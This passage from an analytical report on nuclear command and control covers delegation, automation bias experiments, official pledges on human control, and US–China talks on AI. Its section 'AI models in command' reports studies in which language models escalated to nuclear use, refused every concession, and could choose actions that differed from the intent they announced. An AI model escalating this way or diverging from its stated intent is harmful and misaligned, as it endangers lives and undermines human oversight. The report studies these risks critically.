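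| France after 1991 | No | No | High | Delegative | Delegative |
| Israel | No | No | High | Delegative | Apparently assertive |
| India | No | No | Low | Assertive | Assertive |
| China | No | No | Low | Assertive | Assertive |

Feaver expected trust between civilians and soldiers to lead to delegation, but South Africa and India both combined stable civil-military relations with tight control. Rulers' fear for their own power seems to explain tight control better than distrust between civilians and soldiers does. South African leaders kept nuclear weapons out of military plans to protect the regime, and Mao Zedong worried that a rival who controlled China's weapons would undermine him. Tight control in these states protected rulers as well as preventing a wrongful launch.

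Fear of a disarming first strike doesn't explain much in Arceneaux's cases either. India and China kept tight control for years despite vulnerable forces. He thinks smaller powers respond more to the threat of invasion, which early delegation helps to deter. But China's recent move toward higher readiness is evidence against his view, since it may be a late response to fear of a first strike. A study ending in 2019 would have largely missed that move.

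The available technology hardly explains who a state gives authority to, since Britain and Pakistan both turned down American locks. It does affect how leaders can keep tight control, because those without reliable code locks have to store weapons disassembled, which makes them slower to use.

*Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers* (Arceneaux, 2021) concludes that theories based on the Cold War superpowers do not explain these countries well. Arceneaux later wrote a chapter with Feaver, who had developed one of those theories. According to a review from NDU Press (2024), the publisher of the US National Defense University, they found that regional powers delegate or keep authority according to their own threats, strategies and domestic politics. So not all nuclear states share the American preference for coded locks, although most want to reserve the decision to use nuclear weapons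 to their leaders.

### Are small arsenals easier to control?

Political scientists disagreed in the 1990s over whether new nuclear states would manage their weapons safely. Jordan Seng was optimistic. In *Less Is More* (1997), he argued that a state with a few dozen weapons needs few custodians, that its leaders can choose them carefully, and that it can hide the weapons instead of keeping them ready to fire at once. Feaver and Sagan were pessimistic. Feaver answered that enemies do attack young nuclear programs, citing Israeli strikes on Egypt and Iraq and the American war against Iraq, and that leaders who fear such an attack have reason to keep weapons ready. Sagan expected armed forces to follow rigid routines and prefer offensive plans, whatever the size of the arsenal.

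An American accident gives Seng some support. In 2007 the Air Force mistakenly loaded six nuclear weapons onto a B-52 in North Dakota and flew them to Louisiana, where they stood unprotected for about ten hours before anyone noticed. A country with thirty weapons would be less likely to lose track of six. But the Air Force had decades of experience and far more money for safeguards than a new nuclear state would.

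If each weapon had a one-in-a-million chance of wrongful use in a year (an invented figure), an arsenal of 5,000 would have a yearly risk of about 1 in 200, and an arsenal of 50 a risk of about 1 in 20,000. The smaller arsenal could have much weaker safeguards and still be safer overall. But if its weapons were each a hundred times more likely to be used wrongfully, because they had no locks or because crews had to assemble them hurriedly in a crisis, the two arsenals would have about the same risk.

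Hiding weapons can work. UN inspectors identified 21 Iraqi nuclear facilities just after the 1991 Gulf War, but American planners had known of only eight when the fighting stopped. However, a leader needs to be confident that his weapons are hidden, and he can't find out what the enemy knows.

Arceneaux thinks the optimists and the pessimists both relied too much on deduction. In his view, the optimists ignored domestic politics and the fear of invasion, while the pessimists couldn't say which states would be dangerous. His cases partly support each side. Most of the states tried to limit accidental and unauthorized use, but those facing a much stronger neighbor put readiness first. Britain, India and Pakistan all have small arsenals, but each controls them differently, so arsenal size alone is a poor guide to how a state controls its weapons.

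### What nine secretive states can show

Nine states have nuclear weapons today, which is enough to disprove a sweeping claim but too few to measure how much each cause matters. Britain, for instance, shows that a state can have access to locks, stay on good terms with its officers and still not want the locks.

Arceneaux reports that his theory fits seven of eight cases, excluding North Korea. The eight include South Africa and apparently count France twice. Someone guessing among the three patterns would get seven or more right only about once in 390 tries, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But his three questions allow five combinations of answers, and three of those combinations have only one case each that he could check. Anyone building such a theory also already knows roughly how most of the cases turned out.

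Some of Arceneaux's judgments are debatable. He treats China as safe from a stronger neighbor because it often had twice as many troops near the border as the Soviet Union did. If he had judged Soviet forces superior, his theory would have predicted the wrong pattern. He also counts Cold War France as free of domestic threats, although generals attempted a coup in April 1961. The coup attempt matters less because France had no nuclear forces in service at the time.

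Secrecy weakens the evidence. Much of what is known about India and Pakistan comes from officials and retired officers, who have reasons to describe their systems selectively. A Pakistani official, for example, wants American officials to believe that the weapons are secure and Indian officials to believe that they are ready. Outsiders have also rarely been able to observe the most important fact, which is when officers would receive usable weapons. They infer it from doctrine, storage and exercises, but a frightened leader might act earlier or later than planned.

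### Who would automate first

North Korea seems the most likely of these states to automate retaliation. Kim has few weapons and a much stronger enemy nearby, fears for his regime, and has already promised to retaliate if his command system comes under attack. An automated system would let him keep that promise without giving officers working weapons early in a crisis. Russia is probably next, or is already ahead, because it inherited the semiautomatic Perimeter system.

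There is a lot of evidence against this inference. A machine that retaliates has to detect an attack, and North Korea has no known satellite network for detecting missile launches. It could rely on nuclear explosions and lost communications, as Perimeter did, but a conventional strike could kill Kim without a nuclear explosion, and a power failure can cut communications. The Soviet leadership shared Kim's fear of decapitation and still rejected a version of Perimeter without a human crew. Fear of losing power also does not make a ruler trust a machine, and Kim might distrust one because it could act without him.

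Pakistan also has a much stronger enemy and an unstable political history, but its armed forces have long dominated its nuclear program, so automation would mean the generals handing their own role to a machine. Pakistan's refusal of American locks suggests that it would also suspect hidden flaws in imported chips or software. It most needs to deter an Indian ground invasion, and deciding when a border clash has become an invasion is a political judgment that would be hard to program.

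China has more of the technical means, and its move toward launch on warning gives it a reason to analyze sensor data faster. It could automate that analysis and still leave the decision to launch with the Central Military Commission. China's leaders accepted a slow and vulnerable force for decades to keep that decision for themselves, which is some evidence that they would not give it to a machine to save a few minutes.

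## Experiments and war games: people, AI models and nuclear decisions

Nobody outside government has watched a leader decide whether to hand nuclear retaliation to a machine, so predictions about who would do it first depend on guesses about motives. Researchers have tried to learn more by putting people and AI models into simulated crises. Some experiments provide evidence about whether people would rely on a machine, and others about what the machine would do if they did. These questions are separate because an officer's trust in a program may not match how well it works.

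### Attacks on command networks

A leader who suspects that hackers are inside his command system has much the same reason to delegate as one who fears decapitation. Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer ran war games on this danger with military officers, government officials and academics from around the world, and published the results in 2023. Some teams had a cyber exploit that let them break into the opponent's nuclear command network during a crisis. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) report in *Out of the Loop* that many players with an exploit used it. In one scenario, 11% to 21% of the teams with an exploit launched a nuclear attack.

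These figures support the view that an enemy's command network is a tempting target in a crisis. But they describe the attackers, so they don't show whether teams that doubted their own networks pre-delegated authority or automated the response. Feaver's idea of time-urgency suggests such teams might, but they could also wait, fall back on older equipment or fire early.

Players in war games probably take risks that real leaders would not, because they know that nobody will die. No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, yet at least one group in ten used one in this game.

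### Threats that nobody can call off

A state might automate nuclear launch to gain an advantage in a crisis, as well as out of fear for its command system. Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote about nuclear strategy, compared a nuclear crisis to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out his steering wheel gains an advantage, because the other driver knows he can no longer turn. Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether an automated launch system would have a similar effect.

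British respondents read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. They first read a version in which Vladimir Putin vaguely warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces, then one in which he threatened to answer with at least one nuclear weapon. Some read that Putin would make the decision himself, and others that an AI system would launch automatically when Russian sensors detected NATO missiles or aircraft. The researchers asked how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO ignored the threat, and whether Britain should ignore it.

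The table compares the automated threat with the nuclear threat that Putin controlled.

| Sample | Estimated chance of nuclear use | Support for defying the threat | Estimated risk of accidental use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12 points higher | Lower | 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | No clear difference | Higher |
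| 117 members of Parliament, October 2024 | No clear difference | 9 points lower | No clear difference |

The 2023 text stated that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The researchers dropped that sentence from the later versions because a real system might have an override. In those versions, the effect on the public's willingness to defy Russia was too uncertain to count as a finding, so that sentence may account for part of the original result.

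The members of Parliament thought Russia about equally likely to use nuclear weapons whether Putin or a machine was in charge (38.5% and 39.1%), but they were less willing to defy the machine. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the novelty of an automated system made the members less sure of their estimates, or that such a system would give them a better excuse to voters for backing down. Both explanations are guesses, and the sample was small.

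Any advantage comes from weakening the never side. The threat is frightening because people might be unable to stop the launch, and the public also expected more accidents. That expectation is useful to a ruler who wants to intimidate an opponent. But the experiment made the threat unusually convincing by telling respondents that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on. A real opponent might doubt that it was on, or might not know it existed, as with Perimeter.

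### Would an officer overrule the machine?

A state can also delegate decisions to a program without intending to. If the officer who must approve the program's recommendations always approves them, the program is making the decisions, even if the rules assign them to the officer. Automation bias, or trusting a machine too much, therefore threatens any system with a human in the loop. Its opposite, algorithm aversion, leads people to reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

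Armed forces have suffered from both too much and too little trust in automation. In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot air-defense missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people, and crews' habit of leaving the system on its automated settings made matters worse. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin write in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the information under stress.

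Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, measured reliance on AI in a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Respondents had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, described as coming from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could change their answer. Some read that their adviser had been extensively tested and trained, and others that testing was still under way. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

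People who knew very little about AI changed their answers on an AI's advice about 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% among people with a moderate background in AI and fell to 16% among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this to overconfidence among beginners, who learn enough to be impressed by AI before they learn what can go wrong. The pattern is plausible, but the differences are modest and few respondents were in the most knowledgeable group. The measure also counts all changes of answer, including those from wrong to right, so it shows how much people relied on the AI rather than how often it misled them.

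Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. Of the 529 cadets invited from a compulsory course, 236 took part. The researchers compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets changed 14% of their answers after receiving advice, while the comparison group changed 23%. The cadets were nearly twice as likely to change an answer when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested, and it made little difference whether the adviser was human. Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets have better-calibrated trust in AI, perhaps because of their training.

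The cadets may have kept their own answers more often simply because they were better at the task, which would explain part of the gap. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, they identified 77% of aircraft correctly. The public identified 52%, barely better than chance with only two possible answers. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice from a system that others have tested, so the public's willingness to switch was not necessarily a bias. The public also took the survey in 2022, before ChatGPT and similar tools had spread widely.

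The cadets' trust in testing did not make them more likely to be right, because the adviser labelled as extensively tested was no more accurate than the other in this experiment. Such labels are usually more informative in real life, but nobody can test a nuclear warning program against a real nuclear attack. Petrov distrusted the warning system because it had been rushed, and he might have been slower to call the 1983 alarm false if he had read a reassuring test report.

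An automated aid's good record can also weaken the human check on it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. This is evidence that the shirking Sagan described among guards also happens when people share a task with a machine.

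Surveys suggest that soldiers are interested in AI but wary of it. The cadets were more likely than the public to see benefits in AI and more likely to worry about its dangers. Slightly more of them disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, whereas the public agreed by a margin of 27 points. Kahn and colleagues describe similar results from Paul Lushenko's 2024 and 2025 surveys of military samples, in which some respondents trusted AI in theory but held conservative views about how the armed forces should use and oversee it.

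These experiments are indirect evidence about willingness to delegate nuclear command, because no one in them had to decide whether a program should be able to fire on its own. The cadets could always overrule their adviser, and the members of Parliament were judging another country's machine. Cadets are also years away from senior command, and identifying an aircraft in seven seconds is closer to an air-defense crew's work than to a president's. The results are most useful for predicting how junior officers would treat a program's warning of an attack, and they suggest these officers would often defer to it if they had been told it was well tested.

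### AI models in command

Experiments on how AI models behave in a crisis began to attract attention in 2024. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play the leaders of invented countries. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a US-China war game without nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted when the scenario changed.

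Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, simulated a much longer and more detailed nuclear crisis. He set three models against one another: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair played six games and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two sides were fictional nuclear powers, modeled loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had better technology and the other had a larger army.

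On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides acted at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender through diplomatic protest and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. To simulate accidents, the software had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing any action at the nuclear level with one up to three steps more severe, and only the side that had the accident would know.

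| Model | Won against other models | Reached limited nuclear use or higher | Reached threats against cities or higher | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8 of 12 | 86% of games | 64% | Never |
| GPT-5.2 | 6 of 12 | 64% | 36% | Twice, both through accidents |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4 of 12 | 79% | 29% | Once, by choice |

At least one side reached the level of limited nuclear use in 95% of the games. The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself, in which neither side went beyond nuclear signaling in 40 turns. The 95% figure may overstate how often a weapon was fired, because it appears to count threats against cities, which rank above limited nuclear use on Payne's scale, and because accidents raised some actions above the level the model had chosen.

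Eight of the options were concessions, from symbolic gestures to surrender, and the models chose none of them in about 650 decisions. The mildest action they took was to return their forces to where they had started, which they did 45 times. Models sometimes reduced their level of violence, but after a nuclear-level action by one side, the other side did so only 25% of the time.

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons and lost every time to the other models. In games with one, it always reached limited nuclear use and won 75% of the time. Testing it only without deadlines would have made it look reliably cautious. Payne suspects that training with human feedback gave the model a high threshold for escalation rather than an absolute limit, though he can't confirm this from outside OpenAI.

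### How much of this was the game?

Payne's scenarios pushed the models toward escalation. In one, he told them that backing down would look like weakness and cost them allies. In another, he warned of an imminent enemy attack and wrote that "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate." The only deliberate choice of all-out nuclear war came in that scenario, and Gemini made it. The scenarios with deadlines had more alarming stories, so GPT-5.2 may have been reacting to the stakes rather than the time limit. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the two.

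The rules also favored escalation. The side that took the more severe action gained territory at the other's expense. Players in Payne's game could not make a bargain that left both sides better off, as Khrushchev did in 1962 when he withdrew his missiles in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba. The game also ended at the deadline, before the victim of a last-minute nuclear strike could retaliate, so a player that cared only about winning would have had good reason to fire on the final turn.

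Payne answers that all the models played both sides of the same scenarios, yet behaved very differently. This supports his findings about the differences between models, since identical instructions cannot explain why Claude was aggressive where GPT-5.2 was passive. It is a much weaker defense of his findings about what the models had in common, including their refusal to concede anything, because instructions that punish concessions could have produced that refusal in all three.

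Human players also use nuclear weapons more readily in games than leaders have in reality, as the cyber war game showed, so some of the models' readiness may come from playing a game. But a system used in a real crisis might not recognize the difference, since a program that receives a crisis as text or data has no direct experience of the stakes, real or simulated. Imagining the dead can frighten a person, but it is unclear whether anything in a model has a comparable effect.

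### Asking the same question five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of CSIS and the company Scale AI, avoids some of these problems by asking for a single recommendation with no opponent to beat. The researchers presented eight American and Chinese models with 151 scenarios written by specialists in international relations. Half concerned escalation in a crisis, and the rest concerned arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. In the escalation scenarios, the models had to choose among no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, and a threat or use of nuclear force. The researchers varied the country and the wording and asked every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers.

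The models recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of the escalation answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. They recommended nuclear threats much more often. The combined rate of threats and use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Without human answers to the same scenarios, there is no way to tell whether 23% is high. A nuclear threat may have been appropriate in some of them, and the researchers did not define correct answers.

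The researchers found that the models often gave different answers to the same question. All five answers matched on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24% of them, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The researchers used a setting that leaves some randomness in each answer. Reducing that randomness would make the answers more repeatable, but not better.

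The models' answers also varied by country. They chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often for North Korea, which also seems to be the state most likely to automate retaliation. The variation could reflect real differences in doctrine or stereotypes in the models' training text, and the study does not show which.

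Changes in wording had smaller effects. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike raised the rate of nuclear options by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The other five models showed no significant increase. Jensen and colleagues also cite research in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when asked to reason in Japanese instead of English.

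GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. It recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers to the benchmark, but reached that level in 64% of its appearances in Payne's games. Part of the gap comes from the number of decisions in each game. The two sides made about 31 decisions per game on average, and if each carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include one. A low rate per decision can therefore be dangerous in a long crisis. The rest of the gap probably comes from the opponents, the rules and the pressure in the scenarios, so neither figure is a fixed property of the model.

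### From playing a leader to carrying out an order

Both studies tested models on decisions a leader would make. Payne's models had full authority to use nuclear weapons, so none of their actions in the game counted as unauthorized use. In the benchmark, the models only gave advice. The results are evidence about the models' judgment, which matters for the risk of mistaken but authorized use.

A delegated system such as Lowther and McGiffin's could have the narrower task of carrying out a response the president had already chosen. To test whether a model could do this safely, researchers would need to give it conditions for launching, feed it false and incomplete warnings, and count how often it fired when the conditions did not hold or failed to fire when they did. Payne's accident rule suggests one danger. GPT-5.2 twice chose an extreme step short of all-out war, and both times an error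 beyond its control turned that step into all-out war. A program that stays just inside its limits has no margin for faults in the equipment that carries out its commands.

The benchmark's repeated runs also suggest a safeguard similar to the two-person rule, in which a command system would accept a nuclear recommendation only if five runs of the same model all agreed on it. For DeepSeek, this would discard 78% of the nuclear answers, because at least one other run on the same question chose a non-nuclear option. Like stricter checks generally, the rule would also block a justified nuclear response whenever one run chose a non-nuclear option. It would do less to restrain Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was both the most consistent of the eight models on escalation and the one that most often recommended using nuclear weapons.

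## Official commitments: human control of nuclear decisions and its limits

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have spoken in favor of keeping people in control of nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, which lists no statements from Israel or North Korea. North Korea seems the most likely of the nine to automate retaliation. The seven statements are worded similarly, but they cover different steps between the sensor and the launch crew, and some would let a program do jobs in which people have caught false alarms.

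### What the governments promised

The United States, Britain and France made the broadest promise in August 2022, in a paper for the review conference of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT). They committed to keeping people in control of, and involved in, "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. As Shanahan (2025) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, the paper never mentions AI, and it presents the promise as long-standing policy. Britain had been more open about AI two months earlier, when its defense AI strategy promised human political control "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", which leaves room for such use.

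The State Department put nearly the same sentence into its draft of a declaration on responsible military AI, but the published version does not mention nuclear weapons. Shanahan gives no reason for the cut. The sentence reappeared in the 2024 "Blueprint for Action" from a summit on military AI in South Korea. Pakistan and the three Western powers endorsed the blueprint.

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their statement does not cover the warnings that lead to a decision or the crews who carry it out.

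Congress addressed the crews' part of the process in Section 1638 of the defense act for fiscal 2025. The main passage, quoted in Hays's *On the Precipice* (2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise" nuclear safeguards, including the way weapons function, the validation of messages from command authorities, and "positive human actions in execution" of the president's decision. The passage doesn't mention warning. Representative Ted Lieu and Senator Ed Markey, who wrote the provision, said in September 2026 that the United States "already requires" this, according to the National Herald's *US lawmakers want Trump to seek China's pledge on human control*. Their wording is a little stronger than the text, which states a policy and uses "should".

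In May 2026 the Trump administration promised the NPT conference a human in the loop "in all cases", both for informing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use and for carrying them out. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had required a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" those tasks. General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, used both phrases in his 2025 statement to the Senate, but the 2026 report kept only "in all cases". Although the newer wording sounds firmer, one person anywhere in the process of informing the president might satisfy it, whereas the older wording required a person at every critical step. The change may be only editorial.

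China's arms control white paper of November 2025 says that people must take "ultimate responsibility" and that weapons systems must stay under human control "to prevent unauthorized actions", a concern on the "never" side of the dilemma. India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, said in February 2026 that decisions on nuclear weapons would remain under human control. Russia told the 2026 NPT conference that human involvement and judgment play "a decisive role" in the nuclear field. In 2024 it had opposed putting "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that international law does not define the phrase. Pakistan supports using that phrase for decisions on nuclear use.

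The table shows which tasks each statement reserves for people. "Assumed" means that the text takes for granted that a leader decides.

| Statement | Warning and advice | The decision | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, Britain and France, August 2022 | Critical actions | Assumed | Critical actions |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Section 1638, fiscal 2025 | Not covered | Assumed | Covered |
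| China, November 2025 | Not covered | "Ultimate responsibility" | Weapons systems |
| India, February 2026 | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| US report, May 2026 | Covered, extent unclear | Assumed | Covered, extent unclear |
| Russia, 2026 | Unclear | "A decisive role" | Unclear |
| Pakistan, with the 2024 blueprint | Critical actions | Covered | Critical actions |

### Petrov's job and the dead hand

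In the Soviet false alarm of 1983, Petrov's job was to tell his superiors what the satellites' warning meant. A government that promised human control over only the decision itself could give that job to a program without breaking its promise, because a leader would still make the decision. The 2022 wording would require a person to do Petrov's job, provided the government counted that job as critical.

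Section 1638 also leaves Petrov's job unprotected, but it may rule out the kind of system Lowther and McGiffin proposed, which the Biden–Xi sentence allows. In such a system, a president would choose a response in advance and a program would launch it when sensors reported that his conditions had been met. Officials could say that a human had made the decision, but they would find it harder to point to a positive human action in carrying it out, unless switching the system on counted as one.

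The phrase "in the loop" doesn't settle these cases. The Pentagon's 2012 definition concerns weapons that need an operator to select and authorize specific targets, but a warning officer doesn't select targets. A human in the loop of a warning system might be an officer who examines the raw sensor data, or one who reads and passes on a program's conclusion. The Arms Control Association found no agreed definitions, limits or guidelines for AI in nuclear operations as of July 2026.

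### What American commanders plan

Successive heads of STRATCOM have described AI as an increasingly established part of the command's work. In October 2024 the commander said AI would give "decision advantage", according to *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech by Arms Control Association director Daryl Kimball. In March 2025 Cotton told the Senate that STRATCOM would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making", and he saw opportunities to start bringing it into "the nuclear systems architecture". A year later his successor reported that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" and help interpret large streams of data.

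These statements do not identify the systems that use AI, and much of STRATCOM's analysis is unrelated to warning or launch. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal decision procedures. That is hard to reconcile with Cotton's remark about nuclear systems architecture six months earlier. Shanahan did call it "all but certain" that AI would enter indirectly, through neighboring systems.

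Old equipment has been an accidental safeguard. Many NC3 components are analog, as Hays points out, and the armed forces are only now replacing them with digital ones, which can feed data to a program. Hays also complains that too many organizations share responsibility for the work. The Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, so someone could add a program to one without any single office knowing what it affects.

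### Five ways in

Warning is an obvious use for AI because programs are good at finding patterns in sensor data. But if a single program interpreted both the satellite and the radar data, it could carry an error from one to the other. With the invented figures used earlier for an ordinary day, an alarm from two independent sensors is 91% likely to be real. If the shared program repeated one in ten of the first sensor's false alarms in its reading of the second, that probability would fall to about 9%, although officers would still see two sensors in agreement.

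Fusion programs, which combine images, intercepted messages and reports into one picture, affect what leaders expect before any alarm sounds. A summary that overstated an enemy's preparations could lead a president to overestimate the chance of attack and trust a false alarm far more than he should. This could happen even if every warning system worked properly and NC3 contained no AI. Shanahan therefore worries about tools outside the nuclear system, such as the image-recognition models in the Pentagon's Project Maven and the language models that staff may use to prepare assessments. Leaders may not know that AI has shaped what they read.

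Planning is a third area where AI could influence nuclear decisions. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, wants "rationally employable, limited options" for nuclear use in a great-power war, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026). More options mean more plans to prepare and revise, and an AI model could draft them. The president would keep full control of the choice, but a list of options that left out waiting or understated the likely retaliation would make a mistaken order more likely. Jensen and colleagues found that models' answers vary from run to run, so the list might also depend on which run the staff kept.

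Automated message routing mainly helps with the "always" requirement. After an attack, a program might find a working path for a launch order through damaged networks faster than technicians could. But it would deliver a wrong message just as quickly. If it confused practice traffic with live traffic, it could repeat across the whole force the mistake STRATCOM made in the exercise Blair described. The crews' authentication should stop most such messages, but it would fail if false inputs had led the program to attach genuine codes. Of these commitments, only Section 1638 mentions validating messages.

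Maintenance is probably the safest of the five. Shanahan expects AI to be highly valuable in warhead design, weapon safety and security, with minimal risk in many cases. A program that predicts which parts need replacing could still miss the same worn switch in every weapon of one type, and this common-cause failure would show up only in an accident. Human maintenance has faults too, as the delayed safety kits for the Goldsboro bombs showed.

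### The case for a limited role

American officials who want AI in nuclear operations do not propose giving it authority to launch weapons. Cotton said it would remain subordinate to human authority, and Hays argues that a modernized NC3 system needs AI for resilience, with meaningful human control preserved. Their best argument is that AI could give the president more time to decide. In Blair's timeline the president has about seven minutes to deliberate. If AI shortened the preceding analysis by three minutes, he would have ten, and he could use the extra time to wait for radar to confirm the satellites' report. Agahi suggested that a program that removed false alarms would also help the "never" side of the dilemma.

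Whether it worked out that way would depend on whether commanders gave the extra minutes to the president or used them to launch sooner. Kimball warns that speed may endanger human oversight of the plans as well as the decisions. Shanahan accepts that AI could improve early warning and that people will always make mistakes, but thinks the risks of much shorter timelines or less human involvement probably outweigh the benefits.

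He also describes a danger that none of the pledges addresses, because it comes from an enemy's AI. If an enemy could use AI to track submarines at sea or mobile missile launchers on land, a state would lose confidence that it could retaliate later. Davis's case for delay and Winnefeld's "decide under attack" plan both depend on that confidence. Without it, a government would have reason to launch on warning or to pre-delegate, even if its own command system contained no AI.

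Shanahan wants American leaders to require disclosure whenever staff use generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. He also wants studies of how AI in conventional systems might influence nuclear decisions. The Nuclear Threat Initiative has called on every nuclear state to carry out a fail-safe review, an internal study of how its weapons or command systems could lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorized use. The United States conducted one in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in the defense act for fiscal 2022. A government can conduct such a review without a treaty or a shared definition and act on the results without publishing them, but other states learn little from unpublished results.

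### The US–China talks of autumn 2026

Lieu and Markey wrote to President Trump on September 15, 2026, a week before he was due to meet Xi, and asked him to obtain a Chinese commitment to the principle in Section 1638. They did not claim that China had authorized AI to launch weapons. That same week, a group of American and Chinese security experts warned that an AI system might interfere with a nuclear command network, and that Washington or Beijing could then have only minutes to judge whether the other government had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). This could happen even if both governments kept their promises about human control.

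AI was on the agenda when Xi visited the White House later that month, as Lonergan (2026) notes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*. In November Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the two countries had begun a dialogue on "superintelligence", the administration's term for AI, and were setting up a direct channel for warnings about serious AI incidents. He also expected them to compare ways of keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to the Russian state media report *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (Sputnik, 2026). The channel could help in the case the experts described, if each side believed what the other told it.

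The South China Morning Post reported that month that China, Russia and the United States were discussing a joint commitment to limit AI in nuclear command. According to Fakti.bg's summary of the report, *China, Russia and the US Discuss AI Restrictions on Nuclear Arsenals*, Moscow was wary of formal limits because they might reduce its military freedom of action. The three presidents met in Shenzhen on November 19. In their statement, printed in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), they reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but did not mention AI. Putin said the statement would force nobody to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

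Trump and Xi also met separately that day. Bessent said afterward that both agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement from the talks contains this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the Chinese account, Xi spoke more generally of cooperating to keep AI always under human control.

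Bessent's version covers more than the 2024 sentence because it includes conventional operations as well as nuclear launches, which surely count as major operations. But it is weaker, because the two governments affirmed human control in 2024, whereas Bessent's version requires only that a human be "involved", a standard that an officer who approved every recommendation would meet. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's advice. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments have yet to say which operations count as major or how anyone would monitor compliance.

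Perry World House is more hopeful and thinks AI in the nuclear domain may offer more room for agreement than other questions about AI or nuclear weapons. Other nuclear diplomacy went badly in 2026, when the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range forces expired and the NPT conference ended without an agreed document. The Shenzhen declaration counts somewhat against Perry World House's view, though negotiators had worked on the agenda for only a few weeks.

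### What an unverified promise is worth

Analysts can count missile silos in satellite images, but the images can't show whether an officer examines the sensor data or merely approves a program's reading of it. An inspector who saw the software could not know whether engineers would change it the next day. Physical arrangements would be easier to check. Pravda.ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI* mentions proposals to keep launch systems off any network that runs analytical AI, with links that carry data in only one direction. An inspector could examine those connections if a government allowed it.

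Without verification, a pledge is weak evidence of what a state will do, because a state that planned to automate would also have good reason to sign. Suppose, hypothetically, that an observer thinks a government is 80% likely to keep people in control. If 90% of governments that intend to keep people in control would make the pledge, and 60% of those that secretly plan to automate would too, the pledge should raise the observer's estimate only to about 86%.

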